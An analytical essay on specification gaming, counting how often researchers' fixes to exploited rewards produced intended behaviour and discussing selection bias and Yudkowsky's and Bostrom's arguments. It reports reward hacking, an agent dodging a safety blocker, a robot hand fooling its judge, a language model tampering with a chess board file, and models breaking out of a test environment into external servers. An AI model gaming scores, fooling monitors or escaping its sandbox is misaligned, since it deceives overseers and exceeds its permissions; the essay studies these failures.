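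The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than those trained with continuing feedback, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The predicted reward rose sharply during training while the real score collapsed. The table gives the exploits as described in *Specification Gaming Examples*, with typical scores for agents with continuing feedback and for similar agents trained directly on the real score. Ibarz and colleagues show the scores for agents trained on the frozen model only in a chart.

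| Game | What the frozen model wrongly rewarded | Score with continuing feedback | Score when trained on the real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | Shots that just miss a spider | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | A move that seems to lead to grabbing a key but doesn't | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | Moves that seem to lead to catching a suspect but don't | 52,000 | 42,500 |

In all three exploits, the agent comes close to a rewarded event without completing it. Each clip lasted about 1.7 seconds, and a comparison shows which clip was better but not which moment made it better. The reward model may therefore reward approaching a key as well as taking it. This does little harm as long as agents then take the key. But a new agent can find a way to repeat the approach without ever taking the key, and a frozen reward model will keep rewarding it.

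### Continued feedback as a series of fixes

If the reward model is still learning, the exploit soon appears in the clips. The judge prefers a clip in which the agent gets the key, the model lowers its reward for the near miss, and the agent keeps training with the corrected reward. This is a fix like the others in this report, except that the judge only has to recognise the worse of two clips, and nobody has to work out what went wrong or rewrite any code.

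The method also directs attention to the exploits that matter most at the time. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents in 500 rounds, with clips chosen at random from the latest play. Their schedule works out at roughly 50 comparisons per round at the start and 5 at the end. In a round with five comparisons, an exploit that appears in half of the agent's play will show up in about five of the ten clips. An exploit that appears in 1% of play will show up in only about one such round in ten, but it has also had little effect on the agent's behaviour so far.

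An exploit must become fairly common before feedback removes it. Ibarz and colleagues saw the real score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. They found that such exploits persisted only when the reward model was frozen. They don't report how many exploits appeared and disappeared during training, so the number of successive fixes is unknown.

Human judges introduced errors that more feedback didn't remove. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the player died, though dying doesn't lower the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they valued hitting the ball more than scoring, so agents sometimes got more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. These agents were following the judges' preferences, which differed from the game's scoring. In another experiment by Christiano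 and colleagues, listed in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and a judge who can't see the difference will keep rewarding this exploit.

### The cost of continued feedback

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 comparisons an hour, so their 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours per game. Recordings of an expert playing typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The time and money are small for one game, but people must be available throughout training, and a new agent may need new labels even if an earlier one has mastered the task. The changing reward also makes learning harder, so Christiano and colleagues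 chose learning algorithms that could work despite the changes.

One way to save labels is to start with a reward that is already mostly right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the designer's original reward and learns a correction to add to it. Each round involves training an agent on the corrected reward and comparing its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which can be a simple set of rules. If the designer's reward favours the worse behaviour, the method tries to lower the reward for that behaviour before raising the reward for the better one. This suits exploits, which usually occur because the reward for bad behaviour is too high.

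On a set of control problems chosen because agents exploit their rewards, this method matched or beat all the alternatives the team tried. It also needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It automates the cycle of training, watching and revising that most researchers in the earlier cases carried out by hand. But in these experiments too, a program generated the preferences from the true objective, so the results don't show how well the method would work with human judges who make mistakes like those in Pong and Breakout.

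## How often fixes produced the intended behaviour

With continued feedback, it is hard to tell where one fix ends and the next begins. In most of the earlier cases, the steps are distinct because researchers saw an exploit, changed something and ran the system again. About two-thirds of those cases ended in the intended behaviour, though the exact share depends on how the cases are counted.

### Rules for the count

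The count includes only fixes that researchers made after seeing an exploit. It excludes precautions, such as the fixed cube in AlphaEvolve's cylinder problem, and remedies that someone proposed but never tried. It also excludes planned comparisons, such as the three noise levels for the Khepera robot. CoastRunners, Q*bert and the soccer robot are excluded because nobody reported a fix. Several changes made together count as one fix.

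This section mainly counts cases, because sources often omit how many fixes a case needed. Each case has one final outcome, judged by what the researchers wanted the system to do, so a system that does the task imperfectly still counts as reaching the intended behaviour. If the account ends at an exploit or immediately after a fix, the outcome is "not reported".

When a source says that changes to a test "eventually" worked, the case counts as reaching the intended behaviour after an unknown number of fixes. It is included as a success in the count of cases but left out of the count of single fixes.

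### The 2018 collection

Ten cases in the collection by Lehman and colleagues include a fix, if GenProg's three exploits count as one case.

| Case | After the first fix | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sims, falling towers | Intended behaviour | Intended behaviour |
| Sims, twitching swimmers | Intended behaviour | Intended behaviour |
| Sims, colliding body parts | Intended behaviour | Intended behaviour |
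| Krčah, jumping | Successive exploit | Not reported |
| GenProg, program repair | Unknown | Intended behaviour |
| Ellefsen, food and poison | Intended behaviour | Intended behaviour |
| Ofria, screening test | Successive exploit | Intended behaviour |
| Punch, carbon structures | Successive exploit | Abandoned |
| Cheney, soft robots | Not reported | Not reported |
| NERO, walls | Intended behaviour | Intended behaviour |

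Seven cases ended in the intended behaviour, one was abandoned and two have no reported ending. Krčah's case is not among the seven because his later results on jumping don't rule out more flipping.

If GenProg counts as three cases, the total rises to twelve, with nine successes. The success rate is lower when fixes are counted individually. Outside GenProg, the collection describes ten fixes, two of them Ofria's. Six led to the intended behaviour, three led to a successive exploit, and one has no reported result. About a third of the fixes with known results therefore failed, but researchers who kept trying could still succeed, as Ofria did.

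Including Feldt's aircraft brake, based on the original papers and talks, brings the count to eight successes in eleven cases. Lehman and colleagues don't mention a repair in that case, but Feldt's thesis describes one, and the repaired simulator produced real but unreliable braking. Other documents also support the successes of Sims, Ellefsen and GenProg's sorting program. For Ofria and NERO, only the collection provides evidence that the last fix worked.

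One borderline case is not counted here. Lehman and colleagues report that when researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rates, the rates evolved to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so organisms that stop mutating do better for a while, but they also stop adapting. The problem goes away when selection doesn't require short-term gains, but that result comes from a separate study, so it isn't a repair of the original experiment.

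### Cases from outside the collection

Twenty more cases meet the rules. The first twelve use evolution, and the thirteenth, Eurisko, uses a method close to evolution. The last seven use reinforcement learning, though Cook's case uses only a single step of it.

| Case | Flaw | Fix | Next behaviour | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Massey, physics engine | Violent movements broke the engine | Stop simulating unstable creatures | Swimming and crawling | Intended |
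| Taylor and Massey, swimming score | One push, or unfolding, earned distance | More weight on late speed; other measures | Some swimmers, many one-push creatures | Mixed |
| *Genetic Robots* | Gravity ignored mass | Correct the formula | A leaning triangle, then a falling stick | Intended, after more fixes |
| Ventrella's figures | Heads swung about or served as feet | Penalise head movement | Standing still | Intended, after reweighting |
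| PolyWorld | Newborns brought free energy | Parents supply the energy | Far fewer cannibals, later swarms | Mixed |
| Avida, guessing | Short inputs made guessing pay | Longer inputs | Calculation | Intended |
| GenProg, web server | No test protected one feature | A sixth test | A good repair | Intended |
| AlphaEvolve, triangles | Straight lines passed below the true curve | Score based on a proven inequality | The correct curve | Intended |
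| AlphaEvolve, hidden function | The oracle revealed the formula | Only "yes" or "no" answers | Real but less reliable solving | Intended |
| Sakana's CUDA kernels | Kernels avoided the correctness check | Stronger checks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Suffocation game | Creatures gained energy by suffocating | Remove the strategy | Not reported | Not reported |
| Doom in a learned copy | Monsters in the copy could be kept from firing | More randomness | Dodging in the real game | Intended |
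| Eurisko | Rules favoured armoured rocks | New rules | A different winning fleet | Abandoned |
| Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle | Retreating from the goal cost nothing | Details unclear | Riding to the goal | Intended |
| Cook's bicycle | Staying upright rewarded stunts | Reward speed, then straightness | Swooping, then falling over | Abandoned |
| Brick stacking | Height measured from the wrong point, among others | Revised reward components | Unknown number of exploits | Intended |
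| Hide-and-seek | Hiders could run away for ever | Penalty for leaving | Hiding, later box surfing | Exploit left in place |
| Whidden's Pokémon agent | Moving water made "new" screens | Demand a larger difference | Exploring, later stalling after defeats | Intended, early tasks only |
| Pokémon healing reward | Healing paid, losing health cost nothing | Remove the reward | No loop, few visits to Pokémon Centers | Intended |
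| Go-Explore | A bug supplied endless gems | Discard recordings that used it | Completing the level | Intended |

A few of these codings are debatable. PolyWorld is "mixed" because Yaeger had no particular behaviour in mind. The guessing case counts as a success because Lehman and colleagues report that, in about half the populations of one later experiment, organisms evolved to compare two 32-digit inputs correctly, using between 17 and 43 instructions, rather than guess.

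In 2018, the programmer of a game about evolving creatures reported having to remove a way for them to gain energy by suffocating themselves.

Thirteen of the twenty cases ended in the intended behaviour. So did eight of the eleven from the collection, counting Feldt, which makes 21 of 31, or 68%. Leaving out the four cases with no reported ending raises the share to 78%. The count doesn't cover the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues published in 2026.

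Nine of the 31 cases include a known successive exploit. Of these, four still reached the intended behaviour, three were abandoned and one has no reported ending. The ninth is hide-and-seek, where the researchers did not fix box surfing. None of the other 22 cases was abandoned, partly because a team whose first fix works has no reason to give up. But the abandonments also came early. Punch's physicists stopped after one fix, and Cook gave up on rewards after two.

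### Comparing kinds of fix

Sorting the 31 cases by what the researchers changed first gives three groups of similar size.

| What the fix changed | Cases | Intended behaviour in the end | Known successive exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated world or game rules | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Score or reward | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Conditions of testing and selection | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Fixes that changed the test conditions have the best record of producing the intended behaviour. A plausible reason is that shuffling the food or protecting a test leaves the goal unchanged, whereas a new score changes the ranking of every possible behaviour. Krčah's new score, for example, led to a pole that turned upside down.

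The numbers are too small to establish it, though. Six of those twenty cases had a successive exploit, and if fixes to scores and fixes to tests were equally prone to them, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as five to one about 14% of the time. How the fixes are grouped is also partly a matter of judgement, since the oracle that answers only "yes" or "no" could go under game rules. The number of attempts in GenProg's case is unknown, so the group that looks best may include successive exploits that weren't counted.

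The breadth of a fix may matter more than where it is made, but it is harder to assess fairly because people usually decide that a fix was broad after they have seen it work.

### What Krakovna's list leaves out

The best-known catalogue of exploits is *Specification Gaming Examples*, which Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind compiled from earlier lists and readers' contributions. An older copy has 62 entries, each with a description, a credit and links, but it has no column for fixes or their results.

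Three of the 62 descriptions mention a fix. The hide-and-seek entry mentions the penalty for leaving the play area, and the suffocation entry states that the programmer had to remove the strategy. Only the entry on Ofria's organisms also describes the behaviour that came after the fix. It covers the random inputs and the exploit that followed but omits the lineage tracking that finally worked, so a reader who knew the case only from this entry would think the problem was never solved.

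A later copy, on a page headed *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 entries, some from 2023. It adds columns for the intended goal and the misspecified one, but still has no column for fixes, and no entry mentions a fix. The entry on Ofria now presents the two exploits as alternatives and omits the change that came between them. The suffocation entry now describes PolyWorld's cannibals instead of the original story, apparently because of a copying error.

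Yet papers, talks and the 2018 collection describe fixes for at least 16 of the 59 older entries on the list that mention no fix. So the list is a good guide to the ways a score can fail but almost no help in judging how hard the failures are to repair. Research papers can also leave out fixes when they summarise earlier work. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), for example, describes agents that looped to collect small repeated rewards in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist, and notes that earlier studies of reward hacking only sometimes went on to mitigate it.

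### Experts designing rewards by trial and error

Watching people design rewards is more informative than counting published cases. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called how to overcome such exploits in practice arguably one of the field's biggest open questions, and cited only a few examples of success. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Booth, Knox and colleagues, studied the design process. Of the 24 reinforcement learning experts it surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

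The team then ran experiments in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

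Thirty experts, most of them doctoral students, each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward, which had four numbers to set. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. The researchers then calculated the best possible behaviour under each expert's final reward. 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners.

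Of the experts, 83% judged how good each situation was in itself, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. One participant's reward shows the usual mistake. It gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, although its ranking of the situations looks reasonable. An agent that stays beside the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at most steps, while the walk to the food can take nine steps even in the smaller of the two grids. The chance of getting there without becoming thirsty is then 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

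This is the closest thing to a measured success rate for repeated revision. It is lower than the 68% in the cases, but the two figures measure different things. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy, so they could find flaws that a trained agent might never have exploited. The experts also had only an hour, and not every revision was a fix, although half the participants pointed out an error before changing a reward. On the other hand, the task was far simpler than walking or stacking bricks. Every available algorithm could learn from a reward for not being hungry, so shaping was unnecessary, yet 97% of the experts added some.

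Later revisions were not always better. Twenty-two experts tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in at least the easy layout. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms for another that scored about 1,000. The final rewards may have suited the participants' own settings, which the researchers replaced for this test.

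That dependence on settings was strong. The team trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task, then repeated this with a different discount rate or learning rate. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward did over seven times as well with a discount rate of 0.8 as with 0.99. So whether a repaired reward produces the intended behaviour depends on the learner as well as the reward, and the reward may need another repair if the algorithm changes.

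Two later studies looked at ways to help reward designers. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for a version of Hungry Thirsty, with and without a measure of how well each reward agreed with another person's preferences. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), which was closer to real practice, 11 practitioners adjusted reward weights over repeated rounds. It tested whether the measure led to better-trained agents and less mental effort. Neither study set out to count how often an exploit returns after a fix.

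### Automatic revision

Researchers can now have language models run this trial-and-error cycle. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such methods and found that extra rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. The paper also tested 30 design choices, such as how to summarise an agent's performance for the language model, and found that only four clearly helped.

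More rounds can't remove an exploit that doesn't show up in the feedback. Two of the study's researchers rated how fully agents had completed their tasks. Their ratings agreed well with the official scores for simple robot-arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78), but poorly for humanoid robots (0.26) and for robots that assist patients (0.36). One robot scored highly for scratching a patient's itch, even though at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A method that selects rewards by the official score would keep that behaviour, and a person watching a video can't see the force.

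Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest to testing whether a fix lasts. They applied their automatic correction to four flawed rewards from earlier research on reward hacking. Under the original rewards, self-driving cars blocked a motorway entrance to keep average speed high, a lockdown policy kept restrictions in place when infections were low, an insulin controller saved money at the expense of a patient's health, and a gardening agent went to a spot from which dry tomatoes looked watered. In all four cases, the corrected reward produced better behaviour than a simple reference policy.

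The researchers then trained new agents on the corrected rewards, and these also did well. For traffic and lockdowns, training for longer than during the repair gave the same or better results. For insulin, longer training eventually made the patient's results worse, even though the reward was the same one that had been judged repaired.

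## What the anecdotal record can and cannot support

Fixes eventually succeeded in 21 of the 31 cases, but this doesn't show that most repairs eventually work, because the cases may not be a fair sample of all the exploits that researchers have tried to fix. A case enters the record only if somebody notices an exploit, remembers it, thinks it worth telling and finds somewhere to publish it, and how the fix turned out can affect each of these steps.

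### How the stories reached print

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they called a "greatest hits" collection, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. They wanted to preserve stories that had spread only by word of mouth, and to convince biologists and others that digital evolution can be creative. So they looked for surprise and did not ask how often fixes work. Many of the 32 anecdotes contain no exploit. In one, competing robots lit up when they found food, then drove behind it so their rivals couldn't see the light.

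The organisers don't describe the submissions they turned down, so nobody else can tell how many of those included a fix. It's also unknown how many researchers had a similar story and didn't send it, or how many ran experiments in which nothing odd happened.

Successive exploits look more common in anecdotes than they are, because a fix that works at once usually makes a dull story. Ofria's organisms, which got past two versions of a test, are much more memorable than a corrected line of code. The fix for NERO's wall-climbing robots did work at once, but the exploit itself was funny enough to make a good story.

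Research papers have the opposite bias. They usually leave out everything before the final successful experiment, and Lehman and colleagues add that reviewers often punish authors who depart from this convention. Authors also leave out exploits because surprise seems too subjective for a scientific paper, or because the exploit had nothing to do with the research question. A team that fixed three exploits before its robot walked may publish only the walking robot, omitting both the failed fixes and the one that worked. A failed project may produce no paper at all, and Punch's carbon search might never have become public if nobody had asked for stories.

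Some errors arise before researchers report a case. A fix counts as a success when the researchers saw no further exploit, but some of them may have missed one. Krčah, for example, would have recorded a successful fix if he had looked only at the scores of his flipping creatures.

### One tally, three different rates

Nine of the 31 cases include a known successive exploit. Three different situations, illustrated below with invented numbers, would each produce exactly this record.

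| Invented situation | Cases without a successive exploit | Share of these published | Cases with a successive exploit | Share of these published | True rate of successive exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed fixes make better stories | 2,200 | 1% | 90 | 10% | 4% |
| No bias | 220 | 10% | 90 | 10% | 29% |
| Papers leave out failed fixes | 220 | 10% | 900 | 1% | 80% |

In each row, 22 cases of the first kind and nine of the second reach print. The relation behind the table is simple. Let *r* be the chance that a case with a successive exploit gets published, divided by the same chance for a case without one. Then

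odds in the record = *r* × true odds

The odds in the record are 9 to 22, or about 0.41. The true odds are that figure divided by *r*, which nobody has measured. The true rate would be about 4% if *r* is 10 (odds of 0.041) and about 80% if *r* is 0.1 (odds of 4.1).

The share of cases that include a successive exploit is similar in the 2018 collection (three of 11, or 27%) and elsewhere (six of 20, or 30%), which is mildly reassuring. If failed fixes were strongly overrepresented in the collection and clean successes were strongly overrepresented in research papers, we would expect a wider gap. But some of the 20 other cases come from videos, talks and personal web pages, whose creators also like a good story, and with so few cases the similarity could easily be luck.

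### How Sims's towers acquired a second exploit

Retelling introduces further errors, as the story of Karl Sims's falling towers shows. Sims published two papers in 1994 that deal with falling over. In the paper on walking, he scored creatures by their speed and let each body settle before scoring began. In the paper on competing for a cube, he also made taller creatures start further back. He presents that rule as a precaution that "helps prevent the inelegant strategy of simply falling over onto the cube", and doesn't mention any creature falling onto the cube before he introduced it.

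Five years later, the literary scholar Hayles told the story differently in *The Power of Simulation*. In that essay, Sims introduced the rule to compensate after creatures in the contest had evolved to be exceptionally tall and had controlled the cube by falling on it. The essay cites the page on which Sims describes the precaution. It also mentions a limit on the creatures' height, although the rule only moved tall creatures back.

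Hayles may still be right about the order of events. Sims's paper on walking says only that it "can be necessary" to stop creatures from falling over. The 2018 collection, which Sims co-wrote, later reported that falling towers had evolved in those runs. The contest may also have produced an exploit that went unreported at the time, but the contest paper neither confirms this nor rules it out.

An online encyclopedia's article on reward hacking, which cites both Hayles and the 2018 collection, then merges the two experiments. It describes tall, rigid creatures like those in the walking runs, but it says they were supposed to reach a target and gives the contest's starting rule as the fix. The walking runs had no target, and Sims fixed them by letting the bodies settle.

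Gracie's *AI Will Cheat to Win*, a blog post on reward hacking from 1994 to 2025, gives the merged version in very similar words and adds one sentence: "The creatures evolved a new exploit." Gracie doesn't say what the exploit was, and for the story cites only Sims's paper on walking, which contains neither the starting rule nor anything that followed from it.

Sims reports no such exploit in either paper. The closest is his remark that some creatures in the contest still reached the cube by falling forward. The twitching swimmers and colliding jumpers were exploits, but they came from runs with other goals.

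So the extra sentence has no known basis. Counting it would have raised the number of cases with a successive exploit from nine to ten and lowered the success rate from 68% to 65%. That change is small, but other retellings also make the fixes look less successful. The encyclopedia's account of Ofria's organisms, like Krakovna's list, leaves out the lineage tracking that finally worked. The encyclopedia also dates the experiment to 2011, six years after *Discover* wrote about it.

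### A case that never happened

An anecdote can include an exploit, a fix and a second exploit even when no experiment took place. At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its human operator when the operator withheld permission to fire. After the Air Force trained it not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send orders.

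The story spread widely on social media. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023), a fact check, reports that Hamilton soon said he had misspoken. The drone scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had never run it. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible. It may be, but that doesn't make the story an actual case, although it circulated as one for days.

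First-hand accounts are safer to rely on than retellings, though when and why they were written also matters. Feldt gave two versions of how his brake programs broke the simulator, and the earlier one fits the arithmetic better. A paper written at the time can also correct a detail that later sources get wrong. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle as circling the goal, but their 1998 paper reports that it circled the starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The best evidence, which few cases have, combines a frank recollection of what went wrong with a paper documenting the repaired experiment, as in Ellefsen's food and poison case.

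### The argument from patches

Some writers draw a much larger conclusion from these cases. Gracie describes the sequence from Sims's towers to language models that cheat at chess as one pattern with increasingly capable optimisers. But the theory behind such conclusions doesn't rest on anecdotes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, develops it in the Arbital article on the "nearest unblocked strategy", the strategy most similar to a blocked one that the block doesn't cover.

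Yudkowsky's main example is an imaginary AI whose goal is to produce human happiness. At first its best options are harmless, such as telling jokes. As its abilities grow, giving people heroin becomes the highest-scoring option, so the programmers subtract 100 points for doing that. Cocaine then scores highest. They penalise every prohibited drug, and the best option becomes inventing a drug that isn't on the list. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and the best option becomes building a separate machine to administer heroin, then paying humans to do it, then advertising heroin to volunteers. They penalise persuasion, and the AI goes back to helping people. Later it becomes so capable that the programmers can no longer change its goal against its will, and it finds a way to make human brains produce their own opiates.

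In symbols, let *U*ᵢ be the score after *i* repairs and *X*ᵢ the bad behaviour that ranks highest under it. The programmers subtract a penalty *P*ᵢ that covers *X*ᵢ:

*U*ᵢ₊₁ = *U*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ

In Yudkowsky's sequence, the fix looks successful for a while because the best available behaviour under the new score is acceptable. Then the range of available behaviours grows, and the best one becomes *X*ᵢ₊₁, which closely resembles *X*ᵢ but falls just outside the penalty. The parcel robot's second exploit, by contrast, took over at once.

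Many neighbours are likely because a short word can stand for a complicated set of things. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules that are poisonous to humans has an extremely irregular boundary. A list of forbidden examples is unlikely to trace that boundary, or the boundary of "bad ways of making people happy". Arbital also points out that when a government bans a profitable practice, a very similar one that is barely legal often replaces it. The article therefore recommends that an advanced system choose only among approved kinds of action, instead of among all actions not yet forbidden.

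A robot arm experiment in the 2018 collection illustrates the mechanism without any exploit. Researchers had used an evolutionary algorithm to find many ways of moving a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close, expecting only clumsy pushing. Lehman and colleagues report that the algorithm found ways to hit the box that forced the fingers apart and wedged it firmly between them.

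A closer match comes from the Atari game Road Runner, where agents learn to get killed near the end of the first level to repeat it and collect its points again. In 2017, William Saunders and other researchers trained a second neural network to block the actions that led to these deaths. The agent then learned to die in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker failed. This case isn't among the 31, which is another sign that the count is incomplete.

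The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An article published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, describes his sequence of patched goals. In it, programmers tell an extremely capable AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. They add that it must not interfere directly with facial muscles, so it stimulates the brain area that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

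Bostrom treats limits on a goal in the same way. An AI that maximises the number of paperclips might use up everything within reach, so the programmers ask for a fixed number. But the AI can never be completely certain it has made enough, so it keeps making paperclips, or builds an enormous computer to check. The programmers then tell it to stop once it is 95% sure. According to Bostrom, nothing guarantees that it would reach 95% in a way a human would find sensible.

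Nobody has run any of these sequences. They describe how each patch could fail, and the author chooses every failure.

### Replies, and answers to them

Most of the real projects, including those of Sims, Ellefsen and the NERO team, reached a working result, usually after one or two fixes. This seems to count against Yudkowsky's argument, but selection bias weakens the objection, since nobody knows how many unsuccessful projects went unreported. The imaginary AI in his argument also behaves well after several of its patches. He predicts trouble when the system gains new options, but most of the researchers stopped once their creature walked or their program ran.

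This argument is compatible with any number of early successes, so some other observation must be able to count against it. Good evidence against it would be a large set of repaired systems that stay repaired when researchers train them much longer or with much stronger algorithms.

When a tower fell over in a simulator, Sims could watch it, change the test and run the evolution again, so a long series of fixes was only a nuisance. Bostrom argues that a powerful enough system could prevent its designers from repairing it. In the words of *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to his book, "We don't get a second try". The system might also behave well during testing for strategic reasons, a possibility that Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

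It is hard to judge how much weight this deserves. The IEET article says the idea comes with "significant epistemic costs", and expresses uncertainty about some of Bostrom's other possibilities. If good behaviour may always be a pretence, no amount of it would be reassuring. Arbital concedes that the happiness story needn't end in disaster if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, never deceived them and let them edit its goal, but advises against relying on this.

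Ofria's experiment gives some support to both sides. His organisms behaved differently in the test and outside it without understanding either, so passing a test can be poor evidence of behavior elsewhere. But Ofria noticed the difference because he could also measure how fast the organisms copied themselves in the population. He could also repair the system as often as he liked.

A third objection is that sensible designers wouldn't build an advanced system this way. The commenter who raised it on the Arbital article, apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argues for avoiding systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal and expects most reasonable people to explore more workable designs. Yudkowsky replies that even the alternative Christiano favours, agents guided by human approval, would probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options once somebody worked out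 the details. The two had trouble identifying exactly where they disagreed. The anecdotes are of limited use here because, although researchers have often patched scores by hand, they did so for small systems that could do little harm.

A final objection is that a very intelligent system ought to understand what its designers meant. IEET mentions the critic Richard Loosemore, who argues that Bostrom's literal-minded AI assumes a particular style of design that nobody has to follow. *Superintelligence 12* answers that the AI would know what its designers meant, but its goal would still be to make people smile. Understanding alone didn't prevent exploits in the logic puzzle with the three guards, where the language model described its own proposal as an attack on the simulation. However, the puzzle doesn't test a system whose designers had succeeded in making it care about their intentions,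 which is the case Loosemore's objection depends on.

### Four claims that need different evidence

The record establishes that successive exploits occur. Selection bias doesn't matter for this claim, because one real case is enough. Krčah reported the flipping poles first-hand, with a clear mechanism and a video. Cook described the swooping bicycle in his own paper, and OpenAI's team documented box surfing with measurements. The claim would still hold without the drone case and the blog's extra sentence.

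The published anecdotes are almost no help in estimating how often a new exploit followed a bug fix. Collecting more of them in the same way wouldn't narrow the range of possible rates much, because the missing information is about the cases nobody published.

The anecdotes only partly show whether fixing comes to an end. It ended after a single repair for Ellefsen's networks and AlphaEvolve's triangle problem. The carbon physicists gave up, but that shows only that the next repair no longer seemed worth the effort. Similarly, in Arbital's *Patch resistance*, a problem is patch-resistant if most simple solutions merely recreate the difficulty somewhere else, which doesn't make it unsolvable.

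There is much less evidence that stronger optimisers would behave the same way. Box surfing appeared only late in training. Of the three repaired rewards that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested with longer training, one failed and two held up. There are hardly any other real sequences of this kind, and the four imaginary ones from Yudkowsky and Bostrom would not outweigh four real ones.

Modern systems do exploit flaws, sometimes with more deliberate methods. Gracie describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade asked language models to beat a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 45 of 122 attempts and won seven games that way, for example by rewriting the file that stored the board. Older models tried this only after a hint from the researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI said that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and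 into the servers of the company Hugging Face to get the solution to a benchmark problem. These incidents show that greater ability doesn't remove the tendency to exploit a score. They provide little evidence about repairs, because neither account reports what the same system did after a fix.

### A study that would measure the frequency

Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them. A survey would reach people who have no story to tell, which the mailing lists couldn't do. But it would still depend on memory, and researchers with the best stories may be the most likely to answer. The team also mentions recording physiological signs of surprise while people work, but expects this to be expensive. These recordings would also miss any exploit that nobody notices.

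A better study would recruit projects before their first training run and follow every one to the end, including those the researchers abandon. Each team would write down the behaviour it wants at the start, then log every change to the simulator, the score, the tests or the rules, and the reason for it. A change would count as a fix only if the team recorded which exploit it was meant to stop.

After each fix, the team would run the search several times with different random starting points, because a single run might miss an exploit by chance. People would compare recordings of the behaviour with the written intention, without knowing whether each recording came from before or after a fix. A separate measure that the search never uses would help catch exploits that don't show up on video, such as when the robot pressed too hard on a patient's arm.

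The number of fixes needed is within reach. To estimate a rate *p* with a margin of error *m* at the usual 95% level, a study needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

independent fixes. If the true rate is around 30%, that means 81 fixes for a margin of 10 percentage points and 323 for a margin of 5. Fixes from the same project resemble one another, so the real number would be higher.

Logging whole sequences would also show whether later fixes are more likely to fail than earlier ones. If every fix failed independently 30% of the time, 2.7% of projects would need more than three fixes. That share would be much larger if the exploits that survive the first fixes are the hardest to remove, but data on first fixes alone would not show this increase.

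Booth and colleagues' study of 30 experts showed that part of this is practical, and they published their code and data. However, they used only a tiny grid world and did not count fixes. Systems in which a language model rewrites the reward could supply more cases, since software can automatically save every version and the reason for each change.

The same projects could test the claim about stronger optimisers. Once a team considered its system repaired, the organisers would leave the score unchanged and train again with ten or a hundred times as much computation, or with a better algorithm. If exploits did not reappear in most projects, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction of delayed failures, at least over that range of ability. If they did reappear, the record would gain a series of fixes that worked until the search improved, which it now almost entirely lacks.
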